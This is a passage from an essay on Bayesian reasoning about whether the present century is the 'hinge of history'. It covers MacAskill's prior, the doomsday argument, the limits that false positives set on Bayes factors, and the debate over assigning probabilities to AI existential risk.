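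This exposes a gap in the derivation of the 1/n prior. The self-sampling assumption applies to someone who doesn't know where in history they are, but we know our position fairly well, at least counting from the beginning. Given this, the chance that we are the most influential people is the chance that people at roughly our position are, which depends on how influence is likely to vary over history. It stays at 1/n only if every position is equally likely to be the most influential.

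MacAskill doesn't believe that every position is equally likely. In his chapter, he dismisses Ord's proposal as a "red herring", partly because he thinks the reasons for expecting early people to be influential belong in the evidence, not the prior. He told Ord that he would understand if someone preferred to include them in the prior. The final credence is the same either way, but the choice determines how large a change in belief still seems to depend on the arguments about particular technologies.

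Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, takes the opposite approach in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He puts the probability that ours is the most important century, on some definition, at 15–30%. He first grants the sceptic a prior below 1 in 10 million, because there may be tens of millions of centuries to come. But given how early we are and how far civilisation has come in 10,000 years, he thinks it reasonable to expect a stable galaxy-wide civilisation to start within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance of starting within the next 100. Under either assumption, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one.

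That leaves Karnofsky short by what he calls a factor of about 100 (between 180 and 430 in odds). He thinks unusually fast economic growth, the short history of AI research and specific forecasts about AI can make up the difference. By this point he has raised the probability at least 10,000-fold, using well-known facts and a judgement about what is reasonable to expect.

Other people get similar numbers. A reader of MacAskill's post suggested averaging over simple patterns in which influence rises, falls, peaks or stays level, giving more weight to the simpler ones. He guessed that this would give a 1% chance of the peak coming in the next ten centuries. He raised this to 2%, or an average of 1 in 500 per century, because earlier events can affect later ones but not the reverse. MacAskill's own credence, after allowing for our unusual place in history, was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

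So people whose stated priors differ by a factor of thousands mostly agree to within a factor of ten about how likely the hinge is before considering any particular technology. Starting from that range, reaching 10% requires a Bayes factor of between 11 and 111, which is still a lot to ask of an informal argument but far less than the 10 million in MacAskill's chapter. But all these figures already include informal judgements about how influence varies over time, and people may have agreed partly because they had read one another's comments.

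### The doomsday argument

In an older and more notorious use of the self-sampling assumption, the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie argued that humanity is likely to die out sooner than we think. The only evidence they need is a person's birth rank, which is one more than the number of people born before that person.

Your birth rank, meaning your place in the order of all humans ever born, is roughly 100 billion. Suppose one hypothesis is that 200 billion people will ever live, and another is that 200 trillion will. If you reason as if you were a random draw from all of them, the chance of having your birth rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. The Bayes factor is therefore 1,000 in favour of the smaller population. Someone who was 95% confident in the larger one, after considering everything known about asteroids, weapons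 and disease, should become about 98% confident in the smaller one. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, gets the same result from a very similar example.

A factor of 1,000 is stronger evidence than six clinical trials of the kind MacAskill describes would provide, and it comes from a single number that carries no information about any particular danger. The evidence against the rival population also grows without limit as that population gets larger. If the argument works, a philosophical argument with hardly any data can justify a huge change in belief about the long-run future.

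Most philosophers who discuss the argument think it fails, but they disagree about why. One common answer adds a second principle, the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist, in proportion to their number. The rough reason is that a larger population gives you more chances to be one of its members. Your existence then favours a total of 200 trillion people over 200 billion by 1,000 to 1, and learning your birth rank favours 200 billion by the same ratio. The two cancel exactly, so your confidence returns to what the ordinary evidence supports.

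The self-indication assumption also has a strange consequence, which Bostrom illustrates with a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, one implying that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. Before they run a cheap experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Almost everyone thinks the philosopher is mistaken. Mogensen finds some merit in a reply by Bradley Monton. If both theories predict the same number of observers in the philosopher's region of space, then her being there is a trillion times less likely on the larger theory, which cancels her initial confidence just as birth rank does.

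Rejecting the self-indication assumption also has consequences that are hard to accept. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, published in *Synthese*, presents several cases meant to show that anyone who rejects it must accept the doomsday argument and worse. In one case, from Bostrom, Adam and Eve know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If a deer comes, they will be the only two people who ever live. Otherwise, they will be the first two of billions. By doomsday reasoning, Adam can be confident that a deer will come and that he won't need to hunt.

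A less fanciful case involves a device that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 is 47. Suppose that 200 billion people will ever live if the number is 47, and 200 trillion if it isn't. Someone who accepts the doomsday argument should then be about 95% confident that the number will be 47. This conclusion would be hard to accept, and the paper's author treats such results as a strong reason to accept self-indication. Bostrom is willing to accept that Adam should expect the deer, because he thinks sound reasoning will sometimes mislead people in very unusual positions.

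MacAskill accepts both the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions, and says in a footnote to his chapter that this defeats the doomsday argument but not his own. He is right that self-indication doesn't undermine the 1/n prior, because it makes large populations more likely without changing the share of any given population that can be among the most influential. An earlier essay on the website Reducing Suffering similarly concluded that a random observer is extremely unlikely to have a big influence on the far future, although its author has since added that they probably no longer accept the self-sampling assumption.

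Mogensen goes further and bases a doomsday argument on importance instead of birth rank. Suppose that 10 billion people live through the Time of Perils and that they are the most important people ever, however long humanity lasts. They would be a tenth of all people if 100 billion ever live, but only 1 in 10,000 if 100 trillion do. Finding that you are one of them again favours the smaller population by 1,000 to 1. Mogensen argues that this argument doesn't have the original's flaw. He thinks we could avoid its gloomy conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future, which is close to MacAskill's view.

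### Whether the prior is an informal argument too

MacAskill faults the arguments for the hinge for lacking data, trend extrapolation and a well-understood mechanism, but his own prior lacks them too. It depends on treating ourselves as a random draw, assuming a vast future, counting people instead of centuries, and asking about the top million instead of everyone now alive. Each choice is a philosophical judgement, and changing just one can move the prior by a factor of thousands. The demand for a Bayes factor of 10 million is therefore only as secure as these choices.

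MacAskill partly accepts this. He told Ord that for someone unsure how to set the prior, his own choice would "get washed out" by models in which our unusual position matters. Suppose you have only 10% confidence in Ord's prior, which gives a 1 in 20 chance that the hinge is now, and otherwise give it no chance. Your overall prior is still 1 in 200, and you need a Bayes factor of only 22 to raise it to 10%. But the same method could make almost any claim respectable, since its defenders can propose a generous prior and ask for 10% confidence in it. They have to justify that 10%, and the 2,000 centuries that passed without a hinge are evidence against Ord's prior.

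History doesn't clearly favour either a uniform prior or Ord's kind of prior. One reader treated the priors as hypotheses to check against the past, and argued that a uniform prior would have made it very unlikely that humanity's first million years would include the invention of agriculture and a trip to the Moon. MacAskill replied that this shows nothing unless we know how important those events are compared with what is still to come, which is the point in dispute. Another reader added that Ord's kind of prior would have led people to expect such events much sooner.

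There are still good reasons to start with a low prior. Philosophers have criticized the self-sampling assumption for decades, mainly in debates about the doomsday argument, so it has had much more outside criticism than the arguments for the hinge had in 2019. We can also check that it works in everyday cases. Mogensen gives the example of a party at which the host secretly admires 4 of the 20 guests. If you are a guest and know nothing else, you should be 20% confident that you are one of the four, and if every guest reasons this way, their credences will match the facts. Nobody can run that check on the whole of history, but it gives the assumption some support that a story about a future technology doesn't have.

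Karnofsky worries that a very low prior would lead people who did live in the most important century to conclude that they didn't. He thinks we should distrust any way of reasoning that reliably does this, and that we shouldn't count on overwhelming evidence being available when people need it. But a doctor who requires strong evidence before diagnosing a rare disease will also miss some real cases, and could avoid missing any only by diagnosing a great many healthy people. Whether missed cases matter more than false alarms affects what the doctor should do, but not how probable the disease is.

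The best defence of a low prior is that only one century can be the most influential ever, and this argument needs no theory of random sampling. If people in each of the past 2,000 centuries had been 10% confident that theirs was the one, their credences would have added up to 200. Most of those people had nothing like our reasons for thinking so. But if people in several centuries have equally good reasons, their credences can't add up to more than 1 if they are accurate. A credence of 10% is therefore too high if more than ten centuries, past or future, ever have reasons as good as ours. MacAskill's candidates, from the rise of Christianity to the world wars, would account for much of that limit of ten if people at those times had equally good reasons. Karnofsky's case depends on their reasons having been much worse.

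## Theory: how far an argument can shift a credence

Whichever prior they choose, people who give the hinge hypothesis substantial credence need arguments to raise it above that prior. On the standard Bayesian picture, it is puzzling that an argument could raise a credence at all. Unlike a measurement, which gives you a new fact, an argument only draws out the consequences of its premises, and an ideal Bayesian has already worked those out.

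Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, traces the puzzle to the rule of coherence, which forbids accepting bets that lose money in every possible state of the world. A logical truth holds in every possible state, so anyone who bets against one is sure to lose. A coherent person must therefore be certain of all logical truths, even unproved ones, a requirement known as logical omniscience. Garber finds this requirement absurd. He thinks not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

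The demand for logical omniscience also misrepresents how scientists learn. In 1915 Einstein became more confident in general relativity because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for over half a century. He learned only that his theory implied it, which a logically omniscient Einstein would have known from the start.

### Learning from an argument

The British statistician I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thought alone, and called them evolving probabilities. A chess player who studies a position for ten minutes may become more confident that White is winning, although no piece has moved. Garber examines a version of this idea in which someone who learns that one claim entails another becomes certain of the second given the first, then adjusts their other credences until everything is coherent again. He objects that there are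 too many ways to do this. If plausible premises turn out to entail a conclusion you thought wildly improbable, you can restore coherence by raising your credence in the conclusion or lowering your credence in the premises.

Garber's solution is to apply Bayes' rule only to the claims that matter for the problem at hand, and to treat "these premises entail this conclusion" as one of them, without analysing it further. The rules of probability then allow a credence between 0 and 1 in that claim. He adds the condition that anyone certain of both the premises and the entailment must be certain of the conclusion, and proves that someone can meet this condition and still be unsure about almost every entailment. Someone who reads an argument and sees that the conclusion follows can then update on that discovery as they would on a test result.

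This has an awkward consequence for the hinge hypothesis. Before you read the argument, the chance that its premises are true and also entail the conclusion can't be higher than the chance that the conclusion is true. It follows that

P(premises, once you learn that they entail the conclusion) ≤ P(conclusion) ÷ P(they entail the conclusion)

where both probabilities on the right are the ones you had before reading. Suppose you gave the hinge hypothesis 1 in 100,000 and thought it equally likely that the premises would or wouldn't entail it. On learning that they do, you should give the premises at most 1 in 50,000. Garber lists the limiting case among his theorems: as credence in the conclusion approaches zero, so does credence in premises known to entail it.

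Most readers instead judge the premises fairly plausible and find the conclusion more plausible as a result. Their credences weren't coherent to begin with, and they again face the choice Good's approach left open.

In *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, Eva and Hartmann (2018) treat an argument as a way of learning its premises from a source that may be only partly reliable, and measure the argument's strength by how much it raises credence in the conclusion. Suppose you think a premise is 20% likely, and that the conclusion is 50% likely if the premise is true and 10% likely if it is false. Your credence in the conclusion is then 18%. If a source convinces you that the premise guarantees the conclusion and raises your credence in the premise to 50%, your credence in the conclusion should rise to 55%, which is 50% from the cases where the premise is true plus 5% from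 the cases where it is false.

In this model, a valid argument of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" always raises credence in B when the reader becomes certain of the first premise and more confident in the second. The size of the increase depends on the reader's prior and on the evidence for the premises. Eva and Hartmann cite an experiment by Stevenson and Over in which people judged arguments with the premise that someone with typhoid will recover quickly. People accepted the conclusions more readily when the premise came from a professor of medicine than when it came from a first-year medical student.

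Invalid arguments can be strong too. "If A then B; B; therefore A" is a textbook fallacy, but Eva and Hartmann show that someone who becomes certain of both premises should give A the credence they previously gave it assuming B. A doctor who diagnoses a disease from a positive test reasons roughly this way. A valid argument can also be worthless, and Tod (2026) gives the example "Lia is smart, so Lia is smart" in *Defending Classical Logic against Bayesian Measures of Argument Strength*.

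Philosophers still disagree about the underlying theory. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem of old evidence, and that ordinary Bayesian methods already do. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticises newer versions of Garber's approach as unsound or poorly motivated. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical claims, but concedes that its method of updating them isn't very transparent. According to *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022), there is still no agreed solution to the problem of omniscience. Even without one, we can see that people learn from arguments, and some limits on how much they can learn follow from Bayes' rule alone.

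### The limit set by false alarms

Suppose that all a reader learns is that a convincing-looking argument for the hypothesis exists. Call this E and the hypothesis H. No probability is higher than 1, so

Bayes factor = P(E if H is true) ÷ P(E if H is false) ≤ 1 ÷ P(E if H is false)

The last probability is the false-positive rate, so the Bayes factor of 10 million in MacAskill's chapter is possible only if that rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million. If there were ten million worlds like ours in which this century was not special, and clever people in each wondered whether it was, then on average people in at most one of those worlds would come up with a convincing-looking argument that it was. With MacAskill's guess of 1%, people in about 100,000 of them would.

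A higher prior makes the limit much easier to meet. The rate could be as high as nearly half on Ord's prior of 1 in 20, or just under 0.9% on a prior of 1 in 1,000, and the argument would still raise the hypothesis's probability to 10%.

Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015) argue in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence* that data support a hypothesis only if its rivals don't predict them equally well. The existence of good arguments that this century is the hinge of history is therefore evidence for that claim only if such arguments would be less likely to exist in a century that only seems important to the people living in it.

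The number of people looking for arguments also matters. Suppose a thousand people each try to find an argument for some false claim, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a convincing one. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A reader who sees only the successful attempt could easily think the false-positive rate was 1 in 1,000, when it is hundreds of times higher.

One objection to this limit is that readers learn an argument's premises and how each step works, not just that a convincing argument exists. A mathematician who checks every line of a proof has much better evidence than someone who has only heard that the proof looks good. The limit still applies to the mathematician, but it now depends on the chance that an argument for a false claim would pass such a check, which is far lower than the chance that it would merely look good. How much a reader gains from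 the details of an informal argument depends on how well they can check its premises. If they can only judge that the premises sound plausible, that chance won't fall much, because an argument for a false claim could easily have plausible-sounding premises too.

### An argument with a 30% chance of being sound

A different piece of arithmetic seems to make persuasion much easier. It comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who wanted to know how far to trust reports that put the risk of a catastrophe at almost nothing. Their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world. Such a report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

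P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report argues that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues give the argument a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

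"Probing the Improbable" considers a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw optimistic. It cites an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. But allowing for a possible flaw matters mainly when the reported probability is extreme. If a report had put the risk at 10%, allowing for mistakes of this kind might change it to 10.001%.

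We can apply the formula to an argument for the hinge hypothesis. Suppose you give the argument a 30% chance of being sound, meaning that its premises are true and entail the conclusion. If it is sound, the hypothesis is certainly true, so your credence in the hypothesis must be at least 30%, however unlikely the hypothesis would be if the argument failed. A fairly good argument therefore seems to be enough to reach that credence, without a Bayes factor of 10 million.

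To fill in the rest of the formula, we need to know what to believe if the argument fails. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on the same problem, gives the example of a lottery. Your calculation of Bob's chance of winning could be wrong because someone has fixed the draw, but you have no more reason to think it fixed for Bob than for anyone else, so you fall back on the prior. Falling back on the prior for the hinge adds almost nothing to the 30%.

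With the figures in MacAskill's post, the false-positive limit gives a very different answer of about 1 in 1,000 at most. Both calculations follow from the laws of probability, so they can't really conflict.

They are consistent because a sound argument has a true conclusion, so the chance that the argument is sound can't be higher than the chance that its conclusion is true. If someone's credence in the hinge hypothesis should be 1 in 1,000 after reading the argument, they should give the argument at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sound. A 30% credence in soundness already requires a credence of at least 30% in the hypothesis, so it can't be used to show that such a credence is justified.

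People usually arrive at a figure like 30% by judging the premises one at a time. Suppose an argument has three premises, and you give the first 60%, the second 70% if the first is true, and the third 70% if the first two are. The product is 29%. If you also give the conclusion 1 in 100,000, your credences are inconsistent, because the product should be no higher than your credence in the conclusion. For the product to be that low, at least one of the three would have to be 2.2% or less. You can't tell from the inconsistency alone which premise to doubt, or whether your low credence in the conclusion was the mistake.

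Sometimes an argument should change how likely we think its conclusion is. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even. Most people find that hard to believe at first, but the only premises are that there are 365 birthdays and that births are spread fairly evenly among them, and anyone can check both. But when schoolchildren meet a proof that 1 equals 2 in which every line looks fine, they are right to conclude that one of the lines is wrong, even before they find the division by zero.

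The dispute is about what readers learn from an argument that we live at the hinge of history. A defender of the Value Lock-In view thinks they learn how a self-improving AI system could make its goals permanent, and that their initial credence was low because they had never considered this. MacAskill thinks they may learn little more than that intelligent people can make the story sound plausible. To decide between these views, we need to know whether the premises would have seemed just as plausible if they were false, and a reader's sense that they are 70% likely doesn't tell us that.

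The formula does give a reason to doubt very low priors such as MacAskill's 1 in 100 million, which itself comes from an argument that may be flawed. But the arithmetic is the same as in Ord's proposal to mix several priors, and any figures used in it need defending in the same way.

### Why a stranger's name is worth 20 million to 1

In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Xu points out that people encounter enormous Bayes factors all the time. He once told someone that his name was Mark Xu. Perhaps one person in a million has that name, yet he guesses that the other person would then have bet at 20 to 1 that it was the name on his driving licence. Moving from odds of 1 to a million to odds of 20 to 1 takes a Bayes factor of 20 million. If his guess is right, that is twice the Bayes factor that MacAskill's chapter requires from the arguments for the hinge.

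Xu's 20 to 1 is a guess, and one reader said they would happily take the other side of that bet against many people named Mark Xu. But a simple model gives almost the same result. Suppose 1 person in 20 gives a false name, chosen at random from a million names. Someone who isn't called Mark Xu then has a 1 in 20 million chance of claiming to be. This false-positive rate is low even though lying is fairly common, because a liar could choose any of a million names.

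Another reader compared this with someone who introduces himself as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister. The name might be equally rare, but a joker is much more likely to choose it. If one false name in a hundred were Lee Kuan Yew, the Bayes factor would fall to about 1,900, and a prior of 1 in a million would rise only to about 1 in 500. The reader connected this example to MacAskill's notion of a fishy hypothesis.

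The model also explains why the claim that we live at the hinge of history is suspicious. People who reason badly about which century is the most influential probably favour their own. If they instead chose one at random from 100,000, a conclusion in favour of ours would be very strong evidence, even from people who made mistakes fairly often. On a yes-or-no question, bias can make an answer worthless as evidence. A dishonest car dealer will tell you that the car runs well whether or not it does, so hearing it from him tells you almost nothing.

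Marcello Herreshoff, who also replied to Xu, described a limit on how sure one kind of evidence can make you. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence. Inspecting licences, however closely, can't make you more than 99.9% sure of anyone's name, because the thieves would pass every inspection. Herreshoff concluded that huge Bayes factors more often make an improbable idea worth considering than make a plausible idea nearly certain.

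The ceiling on credence depends on how many convincing arguments for being at the hinge are mistaken for each one that is correct. If the ratio is 110 to 1, as in the invented example used earlier to illustrate fishiness, the ceiling is slightly below 1%. Believers in the hinge don't need certainty, but this is well short of the 10% they would be content with. More arguments of the same kind can't raise the ceiling, because they would be just as convincing if we were not at the hinge.

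Xu's post still shows that a Bayes factor of 10 million is possible in principle. One reader took it as a reason to trust ordinary observation over anthropic arguments, which are based on our position among all observers, even when those arguments supposedly provide evidence of a trillion to 1. MacAskill's prior depends on reasoning of that kind. The reader admitted that the post might only be helping to rationalise a gut distrust. The arguments for the hinge have to supply observations that would be very surprising if it were false, just as it would be very surprising for a stranger to give a particular name if it were not theirs.

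### Adding arguments together

Several modest arguments together might justify a larger shift in credence than any one of them could alone. Fifteen independent arguments, each with a Bayes factor of 3, would have a combined Bayes factor of 3^15, or about 14 million, which is more than MacAskill's chapter requires.

Satvik Beri, a data scientist who commented on Xu's post, thought people become underconfident by rounding strong evidence down to moderate odds, and overconfident by adding up many small pieces of evidence while ignoring how they are connected. He gave the example of a trader who does very well for a year, perhaps making hundreds of successful trades. Markets often behave in one way for a long time, so a single strategy that happened to suit that year could explain all of those trades.

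Arguments that share a premise can fail in the same way. Suppose that if the hypothesis is true, every argument for it will look convincing. If it is false, there is a 1% chance that some shared mistake makes them all look convincing anyway, and otherwise each has an independent 1 in 3 chance of doing so. The combined Bayes factor then behaves like this:

| Number of arguments | All independent | 1% chance of a shared mistake |
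|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 27 | 21 |
| 5 | 243 | 71 |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 100 |
| 15 | about 14 million | 100 |

After about ten arguments, adding more makes almost no difference. For their combined factor to reach 10 million, the chance of a shared mistake would have to be below 1 in 10 million. The arguments for the hinge commonly assume that later generations will have much less influence than we do, and many come from people who read and encourage one another, so 1% seems a low estimate of the chance of a shared mistake.

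Multiplying Bayes factors is also wrong when the arguments support different ways for the hypothesis to be true. Suppose your tiny initial credence in the hinge is split equally between the Time of Perils view and the Value Lock-In view. If there is one argument with a Bayes factor of 3 for each view, each half roughly triples, and so does the total. Two independent arguments of that strength for the same view would instead multiply the odds on that view by nine. With fifteen equally likely views and one such argument for each, the total would still only roughly triple.

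Ord and colleagues recommend looking for a second independent argument because it reduces the chance that every argument has failed. But if the hinge hypothesis is false, every argument for it is unsound, so the arguments' chances of being sound can't be independent of one another. It would therefore be a mistake to give ten such arguments an independent 30% chance each and conclude that at least one is sound with 97% probability.

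### When nobody has found an alternative

Physicists can't test string theory directly with any foreseeable experiment, yet some of them are quite confident in it, partly because nobody has found another theory that does the same job. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that the failure to find an alternative can be a legitimate reason for confidence. This matters for the hinge because it shows that a hypothesis can gain support without new observations of what it describes.

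The proof has two steps. If a theory has few possible alternatives, scientists are more likely to search for one without finding it. Such a theory is also more likely to fit all past and future observations, which Dawid and colleagues call being "empirically adequate". A failed search is therefore evidence that there are few alternatives, which in turn is evidence for the theory.

They assume that the search bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives, and that this number is independent of how difficult the problem is. They also assume that more alternatives never make a failed search more likely or the theory more likely to be adequate, and that a harder problem never makes a failed search less likely. At least some of these differences in likelihood have to be real, so that the search can tell us something. Under these assumptions, a failed search always raises credence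 in the theory, except for someone already certain that the number of alternatives is infinite. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on “The no alternatives argument”*, later proved a more general version that relaxes the independence assumption.

None of this determines how large the increase is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a theory has no serious alternatives and an 80% chance that it has many. The theory is 50% likely to be adequate in the first case and 5% likely in the second, so the initial credence in it is 14%. If there are no alternatives, a search for them is bound to fail. If there are many, the search fails 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. After a failed search, credence in the theory rises to 20%, a Bayes factor of about 1.5.

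The credence that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 77% at the same time. Dawid and colleagues warn that a failed search may support the idea that the problem is too hard for current science more than it supports the theory. If everyone had known that the problem was easy, the same failure would have raised the credence in the theory from 14% to 37%.

Critics doubt that the argument achieves much in practice. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, argues that the proof can't persuade an empiricist who doesn't already accept that theories can gain support without empirical evidence. Tushar Menon argues that the support is significant only with implausible priors for the number of alternatives. In reply, *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* defends the necessary priors as reasonable in a successful research field.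 That condition is easier to meet in particle physics, where physicists argued this way for the Higgs mechanism decades before experiments found the boson.

Defenders of the hinge hypothesis could similarly argue that nobody has found a serious flaw in their reasoning or a better account of what a long future would look like. How strongly this supports the hypothesis depends on how hard people have looked. In the example above, suppose so few people searched that they had a 90% chance of finding nothing even if there were many alternatives and the problem was easy. Their failure would then raise credence in the theory from 14% to slightly less than 15%.

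## Theory: whether the strength of such an argument can be measured

All the calculations so far depend on a false-positive rate, and every rate used has been a guess. If an argument lacks data, trends and a well-understood mechanism, perhaps nobody has grounds for giving it any definite Bayes factor, large or small. This differs from MacAskill's claim that the factor is small.

### Induction, deduction and judgement

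Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, defend a view of this kind about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept a probability estimate.

To reason by induction, a forecaster needs similar past cases, such as the accidents an insurer counts among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. People have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

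With a reliable model, the forecaster could deduce the number instead. Astronomers have such a model for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough about how frequency varies with size to estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs. The nearest equivalent for AI is a comparison between computers and the human brain, but it depends on much shakier assumptions and has no bearing on loss of control.

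That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, supported by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a record would carry over. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections said that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe them.

They also argue that you can't tell from someone's forecasting record whether they overestimate rare events. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of everything they are asked about, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One might report them exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better on the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard measure of accuracy. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each would have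 to make about a trillion.

These figures are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. Asking only about rare events makes the error even easier to detect. If someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, they have probably been overestimating, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the more basic problem, since we would learn little from 300 questions about wars and elections about anyone's skill at predicting the fate of civilisation.

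They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of probabilities that nobody can justify to those affected, but have no objection in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, or to private individuals using them.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied from the forecasters' side. She works for Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions. She mainly argues that people who avoid numbers still make claims about the future, only in vaguer terms. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much.

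Hickman illustrates the value of numbers with two people who disagree about extinction from AI. The sceptic puts the probability at one in a million, and thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day. If that happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman calls the move tenfold, which would have been consistent, but it is a thousandfold. The mistake supports her case for using numbers, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

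Hickman also describes the Metaculus forecast of whether Russia would invade Ukraine. It stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and rose to 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. So a crowd can sometimes combine conflicting evidence about an unusual event into a useful number. But those forecasters were following troop movements and diplomacy week by week, and they found out within three months whether they were right.

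### A range instead of a number

Suppose you read an argument for the hinge hypothesis and can say only that its Bayes factor is somewhere between 1 and 1,000. What you should then believe depends heavily on your prior:

| Prior | Factor of 1 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 | Factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
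| 1 in 20 | 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |

With the lowest prior, the probability of the hypothesis stays at or below about 1% for any factor in the range, so you can tell that the argument is too weak to make the hypothesis likely without measuring its exact strength. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the hypothesis could be anywhere from very improbable to as likely as not, depending on the factor.

An orthodox Bayesian would deal with this by assigning a probability to each factor. Suppose the four factors in the table seem equally likely, and that a convincing argument would certainly exist if the hypothesis were true. The corresponding false-positive rates are 100%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, which average about 28%, so the factor to use is 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6. This is near the bottom of the range because the average depends mostly on the possibility that the argument is worthless. Even someone 90% sure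 that the factor was 1,000, and 10% sure that it was 1, should use only about 10. So a reader who is very unsure how reliable an argument is can end up close to MacAskill's figure of 3 without comparing the argument to a clinical trial.

Many philosophers think assigning these weights requires more knowledge than anyone has. They would represent your beliefs with a set of probability functions, one for each reasonable way of filling in the numbers. You then have an imprecise credence, a range such as 0.1% to 50%, with no view about which part of the range is more likely to be right.

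Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a die to show what a single probability leaves out. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank, so you can be sure that between one and four faces have stars. If the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1 in 3. Lohn proposes that experts report how much of their uncertainty comes from ignorance. An expert with strong evidence on both sides and one with almost no evidence can both put the probability of catastrophe at 25%, and a policymaker would want to know how much evidence was behind the estimate.

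In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves considered imprecise credences as a response to what she calls complex cluelessness, in which we have real reasons to expect both good and bad effects from an act and don't know how to weigh them. Donations to the Against Malaria Foundation are an example. They pay for bed nets that save children's lives, and researchers can estimate how many. But saving those children may raise or lower the future population, and a larger population may make humanity safer or less safe. These later effects probably matter more than the immediate ones. A trivial act may also happen to change who is later conceived, but we can ignore the effects of that change because we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones.

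Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines this problem with the maximality rule, which permits you to choose an option unless some alternative is better according to every probability function in your set. If donating to the bed nets is better according to some of the functions but not others, you may donate or not. Mogensen concludes that this plausible rule conflicts with many of the priorities that effective altruists recommend.

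In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) thinks our position is worse than that, because many possible consequences haven't occurred to us. Even the futures we have thought of, such as an AI takeover, are too vague to value precisely. He therefore argues that an altruist who cares equally about everyone, everywhere and at all times, has no grounds for ranking one action above another. This applies even to work on AI safety, which is positive on some reasonable estimates and negative on others. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional reply.

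One problem with imprecision is that evidence may never settle anything. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If you start by allowing every probability of heads between 0 and 1, your set includes probability functions that a thousand heads in a row would barely change, so the range afterwards is still everything between 0 and 1. To learn anything, you have to exclude those functions, which takes a judgement about what is reasonable. The range of 1 to 1,000 in the table depends on the same kind of judgement. Someone who allowed a factor of up to 10,000 would have to extend the middle row to 91%, and nothing in the argument itself shows where the range should end.

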